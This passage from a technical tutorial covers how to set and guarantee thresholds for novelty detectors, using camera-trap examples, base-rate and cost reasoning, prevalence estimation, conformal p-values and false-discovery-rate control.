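With equal costs, minimizing the loss means minimizing the number of mistakes. At a base rate of 1%, the best threshold is 3.30. In 10,000 inputs, it misses 90 of the 100 novel photographs and raises about 5 false alarms, so it makes about 95 mistakes, against 100 for a detector that never raises an alarm. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, make a similar argument against evaluating classifiers by accuracy. If the classes appear in a ratio of 999:1, always predicting the common class is 99.9% accurate. At that ratio, detector A at its best threshold catches fewer than one novel input in a hundred.

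If missing a novel animal is as bad as 20 false alarms, the best threshold at a base rate of 1% becomes 1.80. It catches 58 of the 100 novel photographs and raises about 356 false alarms. The total loss is equivalent to about 1,200 false alarms, compared with 1,810 at a threshold of 3.30, 1,890 at a threshold of 1, and 2,000 for never raising an alarm. Six out of seven alarms at 1.80 are false, so low precision alone does not mean the threshold was set badly.

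Detector B has the same AUC as detector A but makes fewer mistakes when the base rate is 1% and misses and false positives count equally. At its best threshold, 3.25, B catches 48% of novel inputs at an FPR of 0.06%. It makes about 58 mistakes in 10,000 inputs, against 95 for detector A. A low base rate moves the best operating point to the far left of the ROC plot, where B's curve is higher.

Provost and Fawcett interpret the slope condition geometrically. All points on a straight line of slope R in the ROC plot have the same expected cost, and the cost is lower on lines closer to the top left corner. The best operating point is therefore the last one that such a line touches as it moves toward that corner. In their two examples, the common class outnumbers the rare one by five to one. The slope is 5 if a miss and a false alarm cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much. For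 detector A, the best thresholds in these cases would be 1.80 and 0.20.

A line that approaches from the top left can only touch the curve's convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched over the curve. *The VOROS* (2024) points out that several operating points can be equally good if the hull has a straight segment of slope R. For the ten photographs from the previous section, this happens when R is 1. Their J was 60% at the thresholds 0.48, 0.37 and 0.22 because these three points lie on a segment of slope 1. Of the three thresholds, 0.48 is best if R is above 1, as it is when novelty is rare and the costs are equal, and 0.22 is best if R is below 1.

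When setting C_miss, it is easy to measure different costs from different starting points, a mistake Elkan (2001) warns about in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. His example is a cost table published with a German credit dataset, in which refusing a loan costs 1 if the applicant would have repaid it and 0 otherwise, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. For a novelty detector, suppose a ranger takes one minute to check a flagged picture, and overlooking a new species does damage worth 21 minutes. The ranger spends that minute on correct alarms too, so a correct alarm saves 20 minutes, and C_miss is 20 rather than 21.

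The base rate π and the costs affect where to cut the ranking of inputs, but not how to rank them. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the ideal novelty score is the likelihood ratio, which is how common an input is among novel inputs divided by how common it is among known ones. No other score gives a higher TPR at any FPR. An engineer can therefore improve the score without knowing π, but needs π to set the threshold.

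### What a balanced test set takes for granted

Youden's J is largest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, so choosing a threshold by J amounts to assuming that R = 1. R is 1 if half the inputs are novel and the two mistakes are equally bad. It is also 1 at a base rate of 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and at a base rate of one in a million if a miss is 999,999 times as bad.

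A laboratory that screens samples for an unknown pathogen could well accept 99 false alarms to avoid one miss, but a ranger who sorts holiday photos of zebras probably wouldn't. The problem in practice is that the engineer picks the threshold from a balanced test set without deciding on a cost ratio, so the base rate of the stream determines the ratio that the threshold implies.

Test sets with other proportions have the same effect on any rule that mixes the two classes. The African wildlife test set of Huo and colleagues has 3.4 novel images for each known one. Tuning detector A for plain accuracy on a test set with those proportions would give a threshold of 0.39, at which the detector would flag 35% of known inputs. J would still give a threshold of 1, but that is no better suited to a stream where R is 99.

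### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, not the ability to recognize attacks, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. In the paper's example, a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

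He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, which are log entries of what users and programs do. There are two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. If ten records make one event, 2 of the 100,000 events each day are intrusions. A single security officer, who has other duties, looks at the alarms.

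At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and even a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of only about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000 per event.

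This figure rests on several assumptions, and they don't all matter equally. The precision formula gives the highest FPR that still meets a target for precision:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable FPR |
|---|---|
| 2 intrusions a day, 70% caught, half of alarms correct | 1 in 71,000 |
| Same, but all intrusions caught | 1 in 50,000 |
| Same as the first row, but 20 intrusions a day | 1 in 7,100 |
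| Same as the first row, but 1 alarm in 50 correct | 1 in 1,500 |

The share of intrusions caught hardly affects the false alarm rate a team can accept. That rate rises in direct proportion to the number of intrusions, though Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements. The number of false alarms security staff will tolerate has the largest effect. Axelsson found no experiments on this, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. A team that will investigate 70 false alarms a day to find one or two intrusions can accept a false alarm rate almost fifty times higher than one that wants half of its alarms to be real.

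Axelsson also had to decide what counts as one event, and he admits that he skirted the question. Suppose the detector instead judges each user once a day. With 24 users and two of them under attack, the base rate rises from 0.002% to 8%, and an FPR of 1% would give a precision of 86%. But an FPR of 1% per user per day is hard to reach, because each user produces about 4,200 events a day. If the detector flags a user whenever any one event looks suspicious, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 per event would flag about 4% of innocent users every day, which is roughly one false alarm a day, the same as before. Larger units help only if the detector has a better way to combine the evidence within each unit than flagging it for a single suspicious event.

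The exact figure of 1 in 100,000 is specific to Axelsson's imaginary installation, but the reasoning holds wherever the events of interest are rare. The acceptable FPR is roughly the base rate times the TPR, multiplied by the number of false alarms that people will accept for each correct one. A low FPR is not sufficient, however. If detector A's threshold were set for an FPR of 1 in 100,000, it would catch 1.2% of novel inputs, or one intrusion every six weeks in Axelsson's stream.

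Axelsson compared his requirement with the few published results he could find. He classed some of the detectors as anomaly-based, meaning that they flag whatever is unusual, as a novelty detector does. All of these had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some others came close to what he required, including the best signature-based system, which looks for known patterns of attack. He thought it an open question whether those results would hold outside the tests.

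### Estimating the base rate from the alarm rate

The slope condition needs π, which the engineer rarely knows. The detector's own alarms provide an estimate. The share of inputs that it flags is

alarm rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

and solving for π gives

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the stream of 10,000 photographs, detector A at t = 1 flags 16.55% of the inputs. Subtracting the FPR of 15.87% leaves 0.68%, and dividing that by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, 68.3%, gives a base rate of 1%.

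Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. Machine learning researchers call it adjusted count, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) covers it among other methods.

Nearly all of detector A's alarms are false, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, the alarm rate and the FPR. With the same alarm rate, the formula would give a base rate of 2.4% if the true FPR were 14.87% instead of 15.87%, and −0.5% if it were 16.87%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often yields negative values, and criticise its usual confidence intervals for treating the test's error rates as known when they are only estimates from data.

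That second source of error can be much larger than the uncertainty from the stream. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through an HIV survey of pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test's false positive rate came from a validation study that included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

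A 2020 antibody survey for Covid-19 in Santa Clara County, California, had the same difficulty. The raw prevalence was 1.5% and the test's estimated false positive rate was 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds that, once the uncertainty in the false positive rate is included, the probability distribution for the true prevalence has a second peak at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also finds that the data alone can't rule out a prevalence of 0%. It estimates that lowering the assumed false positive rate by one point raises the prevalence by about 1.3 points, which is what the formula gives for a test that detects 80% of infections.

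A higher threshold makes the estimate more stable, because fewer of the alarms are false. Suppose the engineer measures detector A's FPR on 1,000 known samples, counts alarms in a stream of 10,000 inputs with a base rate of 1%, and somehow knows the TPR exactly:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Alarm rate | Standard error of the estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 16.55% | 1.8 points |
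| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2.75% | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 0.29% | 0.8 points |

Even at the threshold of 3, the standard error is almost as large as the base rate. The estimate also depends more on the TPR at that threshold, and the TPR comes from held-out classes that may not resemble the novel inputs in the stream. If the detector caught 8% of the novel inputs in the stream instead of 16%, the estimate would be 0.5% instead of 1%.

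A novelty detector with a very high threshold may raise no alarms, either because nothing novel arrived or because it missed what did. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a similar problem in an AI judge that checks the conversations of automated transaction agents for failures and catches only about a fifth of the failure patterns. When the judge reports a failure rate of 0%, scaling up that rate to correct for missed failures still gives 0%, and the paper concludes that only independent checks by people can establish the true rate.

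The problem with the TPR would remain even with a luckier choice of held-out classes. In *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that one cannot determine the share of a new class from unlabelled data without assuming something about that class. For example, a stream with 5% novel inputs has exactly the same mix of images as one with 1% if four fifths of its novel inputs look just like known animals. Existing methods assume, for example, that the share is already known or that some kinds of input occur only in the novel class. Liu and colleagues instead assume a particular mathematical relation between the distributions of all the classes.

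Without any such assumption, the alarm rate still gives a lower limit on π. Because the TPR cannot exceed 100%, π is at least (alarm rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR), which is 0.81% in the example. This limit requires an accurate FPR. The same reasoning gives no upper limit.

### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

Some detectors output a probability that the input is novel instead of a raw score. The probability is calibrated if, among the inputs that get a probability of 30%, about 30% are novel. But a detector calibrated on a balanced test set is calibrated only for streams where half the inputs are novel. Bayes' rule gives the correction. If p is the probability at the old base rate π, the probability at a new base rate π′ is

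p′ = p × (π′/π) / [p × (π′/π) + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

Elkan proves an equivalent formula, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the version for any number of classes. If detector A scores an input at 2, the probability that the input is novel is 88% in a balanced stream and 6.9% in a stream where 1% of inputs are novel.

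The corrected probability p′ can then be compared directly with the cost-based cut-off from the previous section, C_false / (C_false + C_miss). For equal costs the cut-off is 50%, and at a base rate of 1% detector A's p′ reaches 50% at a score of 3.30, the same threshold that the slope condition gave. Moving the threshold and correcting the probabilities lead to the same decision, but correcting them also gives a ranger a probability to read. Neither requires retraining the detector.

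The correction needs calibrated probabilities, and a classifier's softmax scores aren't calibrated. Elkan makes a similar point about naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 even though they rank the inputs well. He recommends finding the threshold for such a classifier by experiment.

Saerens and colleagues also showed how to estimate the new base rate when it is unknown. Their procedure starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects the probability of every input in the new data to match the current estimate, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing. Unlike the alarm-rate formula, this procedure uses the full probabilities, not just which side of a threshold they fall on.

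They tested it on an artificial dataset with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each class, then varied the share of one class in the test data from 10% to 90%. When the true share was 10%, their procedure estimated 14.7%, and the equivalent of the alarm-rate formula estimated 18.1%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% without correction to 93.6% with their procedure, and to 94.0% with the true share. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer, and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders.

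The gains are real, but 10% is a high base rate for novelty. The base-rate estimates were also biased towards 50%, the rate in the training data, by almost five percentage points when the true rate was low. At a true base rate of 1%, a bias of that size would make novel inputs seem about six times as common as they are. If misses and false alarms count equally, detector A's threshold would then be 2.4 instead of 3.3, and it would raise about 16 times as many false alarms.

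*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested this kind of adjustment on 30 medical image-classification tasks and found that using an estimate of the new base rate improved decisions without any newly labelled images. The rare class in these tasks is a known disease, so its frequency can be estimated from earlier patients, but no such record exists for a class that nobody has seen.

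### The assumption of fixed score distributions

Every calculation in this section assumes that only π changes between the test set and the stream. Known inputs must have the same score distribution in both, and so must novel inputs. Both Elkan and Saerens et al. state this assumption. It is natural if the test set is a random sample of each class, but in practice the classes often come from different sources.

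Medical researchers have studied what happens when the assumption fails. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study recruits 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test is right for 97% of each group. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 78%. In a second study, of a general population, the test detects 72% of infections and clears 92% of healthy people, which gives a precision of 50% at the same base rate. The first study compared clearly ill people with people who had no symptoms, and left out the doubtful cases in between.

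A balanced novelty test set is built much like that first study, especially if the novel images come from a different dataset. The base rate formula corrects the precision measured on such a set for the rarity of novel inputs, but not for test inputs that were too easy.

The error can go in either direction. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between a test's error rates and the prevalence of the disease. The share of healthy people correctly cleared fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. For those tests, moving to a population where the disease is rarer would produce fewer false alarms than the formula predicts, but usually more misses.

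High thresholds are especially sensitive to a change in the known inputs. If a season of fog raises all of detector A's known scores by 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation, the FPR at the threshold of 1 rises from 15.9% to 21.2%, an increase of a third. At the threshold of 3.30, the FPR doubles, and precision at a base rate of 1% drops from 67% to 50%. Axelsson suspected that tests of intrusion detectors missed this weakness. In the largest evaluation he reviewed, the attacks changed between training and test, but he believed the harmless traffic did not, so the evaluation did not test how the detectors would react to new kinds of harmless traffic.

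The same fog would also inflate the estimate of the base rate. Even with no novel animals in the stream, the alarm rate at t = 1 would be 21.2%, and the formula would give a base rate of 7.8%. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that, in general, the conditions earlier work relied on to identify a novel class are no longer sufficient when the known classes also change. An engineer who sees the alarm rate rise therefore has to look at some of the flagged photographs before deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold.

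## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The slope condition in the previous section gives the best threshold if you know the base rate, how much each kind of error matters, and the score distributions of both classes. An engineer about to switch on a camera trap typically has only a large collection of photographs from known classes. Those are enough to choose a threshold with a proven limit on the false alarm rate. With an unlabelled sample from the camera's stream and an upper limit on the base rate, the engineer can guarantee the detection rate instead.

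### The quantile rule

Suppose the engineer wants an FPR of at most α. The simplest method uses a calibration set of known samples kept out of both training and the final test. The engineer scores these samples and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores, which is the lowest threshold that flags no more than a share α of them. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) sets its threshold this way and gives 1% as an example of α.

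With 100 calibration samples and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score. Another known photograph is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions in the ranking, and the detector flags it if it lands in the top five. The chance of that is 5/101, or just under 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 100 calibration samples, the FPR falls between 1.6% and 9.9% for 95% of such sets. With 1,000 samples, the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%.

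### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number for each input. For an input with novelty score s and a calibration set of n known samples, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

The ten known photographs from the first section can serve as a small calibration set. Only one of them, at 0.41, scores higher than the giraffe, at 0.37, so the giraffe's p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. A photograph with a score of 0.48 scores higher than all ten, so its p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, the lowest possible with ten calibration samples. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most α is equivalent to the quantile rule.

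If an input is known, the chance that its p-value is u or less is at most u, for any u between 0 and 1. The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration samples and the new known input does not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a single random shift affects every measurement. Similarly, a smudge on the lens that raises all scores by the same amount, in the calibration set and in the stream, does not change their ranking, but a smudge that appears after calibration breaks exchangeability.

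The condition applies only to known inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that the novel inputs may depend on one another, as photographs of a single herd do.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

When novelty is rare, a detector with an FPR of 5% still raises mostly false alarms. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures the alarms directly: it is the expected share of flagged inputs that are known, with a batch that has no flags counting as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that keeps the FDR of a batch of m inputs below a target α:

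1. Compute the p-value of every input.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with the limit αk/m.
4. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
5. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

This invented example uses a batch of ten inputs, 99 calibration samples and a target of 10%. Five of the ten p-values are above 0.30.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit αk/m | Within the limit? |
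|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | No |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the first four inputs, including the one at rank 2 that exceeded its own limit. The effective cut-off is 0.04. If the inputs at ranks 3 and 4 had ordinary p-values such as 0.35 and 0.40, the procedure would flag only the first input and the cut-off would be 0.01. The input at rank 2 would then pass as known, although its p-value is the same.

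The reason this works is easier to see in terms of scores. At threshold t, the calibration set predicts about

m × (1 + number of calibration scores at or above t) / (n + 1)

false alarms in the batch. Marandon and colleagues point out that the procedure is equivalent to dividing this prediction by the number of inputs flagged and taking the lowest threshold at which the ratio is still at most α. In the example, a cut-off of 0.04 predicts 0.4 false alarms among ten inputs, which is 10% of the four flags. More inputs with high scores make the denominator larger, so the threshold can drop further.

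The prediction treats all m inputs as known, which is slightly too cautious. The true FDR is at most α(1 − π), where π is the novel share of the batch. If the target is 10% and half the batch is novel, the true FDR is at most 5%. Some variants estimate the known share from the number of large p-values, which come mostly from known inputs, and raise the cut-off accordingly. These variants help little when few inputs are novel, because 1 − π is already close to 1.

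All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set. If its scores are low by chance, every p-value comes out too small, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. The original proof by Benjamini and Hochberg assumed independent p-values, so it does not cover this case. A later proof also allows a form of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value for one known input never makes larger p-values for the others less likely. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that conformal p-values have this property, so the FDR guarantee holds, though only on average over calibration sets. The same paper constructs p-values that are valid, with high probability, for the particular calibration set in use, but these detect fewer novel inputs on average.

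Even when the FDR is controlled at 10% per batch, more than 10% of all alarms can be false. If a batch contains only known inputs, every flag in it is false, so the FDR is the chance that the procedure flags anything. With a target of 10%, that can happen in one such batch in ten. If a camera sends one batch a day and a novel animal turns up on one day of the year, the guarantee allows false alarms on about 36 of the other days.

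### How many calibration samples rare novelty needs

Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains ten novel ones and the target FDR is 10%. To flag ten inputs, the procedure needs ten p-values of at most 0.1 × 10/1,000 = 0.001. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set needs at least 999 samples. With exactly 999, each of the ten inputs has to score higher than every calibration sample. If only nine inputs do, the procedure flags nothing.

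Even a perfect detector faces this requirement. If it flags exactly the novel inputs, the p-values have to be at most απ, whatever the size of the batch:

| Novel share of the batch | Largest allowed p-value | Calibration samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 99 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| One in a million | 0.0000001 | 9,999,999 |

An imperfect detector flags fewer novel inputs and so needs a stricter cut-off. At an FPR of 0.1%, detector A catches 14% of novel inputs, which is one or two of the ten. The procedure would practically never reach ten flags, so with 999 calibration samples it would almost always flag nothing. Detector B catches about half of the ten at that FPR, but with 999 calibration samples the procedure would usually still flag nothing. With a very large calibration set, it would flag about five inputs using B, nearly all of them novel.

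As a general rule, Marandon and colleagues say the calibration set should have more than m/(αM) samples, where M is the number of flags one can count on. If one has no such expectation, M is 1 and the rule gives 10,000 samples for this batch. When known samples are plentiful, they recommend a calibration set as large as the batch, which is enough only if the procedure is likely to raise about 1/α flags or more.

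### Learning the score from unlabelled inputs

The FDR guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because a useless score rarely flags anything. The number of novel inputs the procedure finds, however, depends on the score. A detector trained only on known samples relies on assumptions about what novel inputs look like, but an unlabelled batch from the stream contains examples of them.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed how to use such a batch without labels. Let h_known, h_novel and h_mixed be the probability densities of known, novel and unlabelled inputs. Since the unlabelled inputs are a mixture,

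h_mixed / h_known = (1 − π) + π × h_novel / h_known

The ratio on the right, h_novel / h_known, is the ideal novelty score from the previous section. If π is above zero, the ratio on the left increases with the ratio on the right, so both rank inputs identically. An engineer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell known samples from unlabelled ones, set its threshold for the desired FPR, and get the best detector for novel inputs without knowing π.

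This is harder in practice when novel inputs are rare. If 1% of the unlabelled inputs are novel, a classifier that flags half a percentage point fewer unlabelled inputs than the best classifier at the same FPR may be missing half of all novel inputs. If there are no novel inputs, the classifier is trained to separate two groups with the same distribution, and the scores it learns are noise. To address this, Blanchard and colleagues add a few artificial points, spread evenly over the input space, to the unlabelled sample. When there is no real novelty, the classifier then learns to flag regions where known samples are sparse, as a conventional detector does.

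AdaDetect, the method of Marandon and colleagues, combines this idea with FDR control. It splits the known samples into two parts and mixes the second part with the unlabelled batch. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from the mixture, and uses the estimated probability that an input belongs to the mixture as the novelty score. The second part also serves as the calibration set for the p-values. The training labels do not distinguish calibration samples from batch inputs within the mixture, so the known inputs in the batch and the calibration samples remain exchangeable.

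They tested it on six datasets, with 1,000 inputs per batch, 10% of them novel, and a target FDR of 10%. The average measured FDR over 100 runs was at or below 10% for every method on every dataset. The share of novel inputs found varied enormously:

| Dataset | Isolation forest, trained on known samples only | AdaDetect with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% |
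| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% |
| MNIST digits | 0% | 3% |

Using a convolutional neural network, which suits images, raised the share of novel digits that AdaDetect found to 93%. A detector with a similar network trained only on known digits found 3%. All of these detectors have the same error-rate guarantee.

The 10% share of novel samples in the test was also favourable to AdaDetect. In the full credit-card dataset, 492 of 284,807 records are novel, or 0.17%, which is about two in a batch of 1,000. With 1,000 calibration samples, as in the test, AdaDetect has to flag at least ten inputs or none. Marandon and colleagues acknowledge that when novelties are very sparse, a classifier trained this way can do worse than a simpler detector that learns only from known samples. They also warn that the result depends on the random split, so a researcher could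 try several splits and report the best.

### Detection power when the novel share doubles

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, varied the novel share directly. They look for values that are unusual in their context, such as a number of bicycle rentals that would be normal at 8:00 but not at 3:00. Their method, DEL, compares each input mainly with others from a similar context and also learns from the unlabelled batch. They simulated batches of 1,000 inputs with 500 calibration samples, and compared DEL with plain conformal p-values and with an earlier localized method. The target FDR was 20%. For a score based on prediction error, the share of novel inputs found was as follows, with the measured FDR in brackets:

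| Novel share | Plain conformal | Earlier localized method | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% (10.8%) | 4.6% (14.8%) | 11.6% (15.3%) |
| 15% | 26.1% (9.5%) | 34.1% (20.6%) | 46.7% (14.6%) |
| 20% | 56.7% (13.1%) | 62.0% (19.3%) | 75.5% (15.5%) |

When the novel share doubled, the proportion of novel inputs that DEL found rose more than sixfold, and the proportion found with plain conformal p-values rose eightfold. With more novel inputs in the batch, the procedure could flag more inputs and relax its cut-off, even though the detectors' task was no easier. The effect is the same but less steep for Detector A in a very large batch with a target of 20%. It would catch 5% of novel inputs at a base rate of 1%, 35% at 10% and 51% at 20%.

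DEL and plain conformal p-values kept the FDR within the target throughout. The earlier localized method exceeded the target by 0.6 points in one simulated setting, which could be chance. But on real bicycle-rental data with 10% artificial novelties, its FDR was 23.8%, with a standard error of half a point. Wu and colleagues attribute this to dependence between records over time. Their figures for DEL's detection rate are uncertain, since another of their experiments with the same novel share and batch size gives 66.8% instead of 75.5%. This difference is large, but much smaller than the rise in detection rate when the novel share increases from 10% to 20%.

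### Guaranteeing the detection rate instead

A limit on false alarms does little to help if missing a novel input is dangerous. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) guarantee that the detector catches a chosen share of novel inputs, such as 95%, and accept whatever FPR results. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the detection rate is close to the target with high probability. One of their examples is a survey of freshwater insects, where biologists may have a reasonable idea of how many specimens belong to species outside the training set.

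The method needs a set of known samples, an unlabelled mixed sample and the novel share π of that sample, or an upper bound on it. Let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The mixed sample satisfies F_mixed = (1 − π)F_known + πF_novel, so

F_novel = (F_mixed − (1 − π)F_known) / π

The engineer estimates F_mixed and F_known by counting, calculates F_novel, and picks the highest threshold at which F_novel is at most 5%.

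For detector A and a mixed sample that is 10% novel, 63.87% of known scores and 57.98% of mixed scores lie below 0.355. The formula gives (0.5798 − 0.9 × 0.6387) / 0.1, or about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.355 misses about 5% of novel inputs. An error of one percentage point in the mixed sample's figure would shift the estimate of F_novel by ten percentage points, or by a hundred if only 1% of the sample were novel.

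The required sample size therefore grows roughly as 1/π². To guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a threshold aimed at catching 95% of novel inputs catches at least 90%, the theorem asks for this many samples in each of the two sets:

| Novel share of the mixed sample | Samples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

Liu and colleagues found these numbers too pessimistic. In their simulations, 10,000 samples per set were generally enough at the larger novel shares, but the detection rate often fell short when both the sample and the novel share were small. They suggest enriching the mixed sample with novel inputs where possible. The threshold remains valid in a stream with a different base rate.

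On benchmark datasets with the largest samples, the detection rate was close to 95%, but the false positive rate ranged from 0.06% to 85% across six tabular datasets. A false positive rate of 85% makes the guarantee nearly useless, since flagging every input would also catch every novel one.

An upper bound on π preserves the guarantee if novel inputs tend to score higher than known ones, but a loose bound can raise the FPR much more than the detection rate. Using 11% instead of the true 10% for detector A lowers the threshold from 0.355 to about −0.21. The detection rate rises from 95% to 98.6%, and the FPR rises from 36% to 58%. Liu and colleagues measured the same pattern on their tabular datasets. Overestimating π by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 points and the FPR by as much as 24.6 points.

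The guarantee also assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. If the sample contains giraffes and the next new animal is an aardvark, the 95% figure does not apply to the aardvark. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, states that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs that the detector misses.

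### Where the upper bound on the novel share can come from

π cannot be determined from unlabelled data if some novel inputs look just like known ones. This ambiguity disappears if the novel distribution is what Blanchard and colleagues call proper, meaning that it is not itself a mixture containing some share of the known distribution. Then π is the smallest novel share that can explain the difference between the known and unlabelled data, and it could be calculated exactly if the known and unlabelled distributions were known perfectly.

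They also show how to approach that value from below. The lower limit from the previous section, (alarm rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR), holds for any detector at any threshold, and its highest value over all possible detectors is exactly π when the novel distribution is proper. For detector A in a stream with 1% novel inputs, the limit rises from 0.81% at a threshold of 1 to 0.99% at a threshold of −1, because hardly any novel inputs score below −1. But at −1 the detector flags 84% of all inputs, and with 10,000 inputs, chance variation in the alarm rate alone gives the limit a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

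Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound on the proportion of novel samples holds for every proper novel distribution, unless the inputs can take only finitely many values. A novel class can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from the known ones, so no finite sample can rule out that many such inputs are present. Liu and colleagues need such an upper bound, which has to come from outside the unlabelled scores, for example from people who inspect and label a random sample of the stream, or from a further assumption about the novel class.

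### Single inputs and drifting known classes

A p-value is not the probability that an input is known. At a base rate of 1%, an input to which detector A gives a score of 2.33 has a p-value of about 0.01 but an 87% chance of being known. The FDR is an average over all flagged inputs, and flags near the cut-off are more likely to be false. In a large batch that is 10% novel, with a target FDR of 10%, about 9% of detector A's flags are false, but the share is 18% among inputs right at the cut-off. A ranger who can check only some of the flags should therefore start with the highest scores.

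The quantile rule likewise limits the FPR over all known inputs together, not for each kind separately. If one photograph in ten is an infrared night shot, an overall FPR of 5% could mean 2% for daylight shots and 32% for night shots.

If the known inputs drift away from the calibration set, the proofs no longer apply. In the same batch, suppose that fog raises all known scores by 0.2, as in the previous section, after the engineer has collected the calibration set. Because more scores are now high, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lowers its threshold slightly, and the true FDR rises from 9% to 16% without any sign in the output.

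Some shifts do less damage than this. Wu and colleagues changed the distribution of the context variable in their simulated batches but not in the calibration data. Moving its mean or increasing its variance did not raise DEL's FDR. Reducing its variance tended to raise the FDR, which still stayed near the target when the variance was halved. The relation between the context and the measured value stayed the same for known inputs in that test, so the shift was milder than fog that alters the scores themselves.

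Marandon and colleagues suggest treating several kinds of known input as one mixture, which restores exchangeability if the calibration set and the stream contain them in the same proportions. For a camera trap, that means calibrating on photographs from all seasons and hours, in the proportions expected during use. The detector can also be recalibrated on recent photographs, but someone has to check that they contain no novel animals. Any novel animals left in the set will raise the threshold and make similar animals harder to detect.

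## What accuracy on a balanced test set measures

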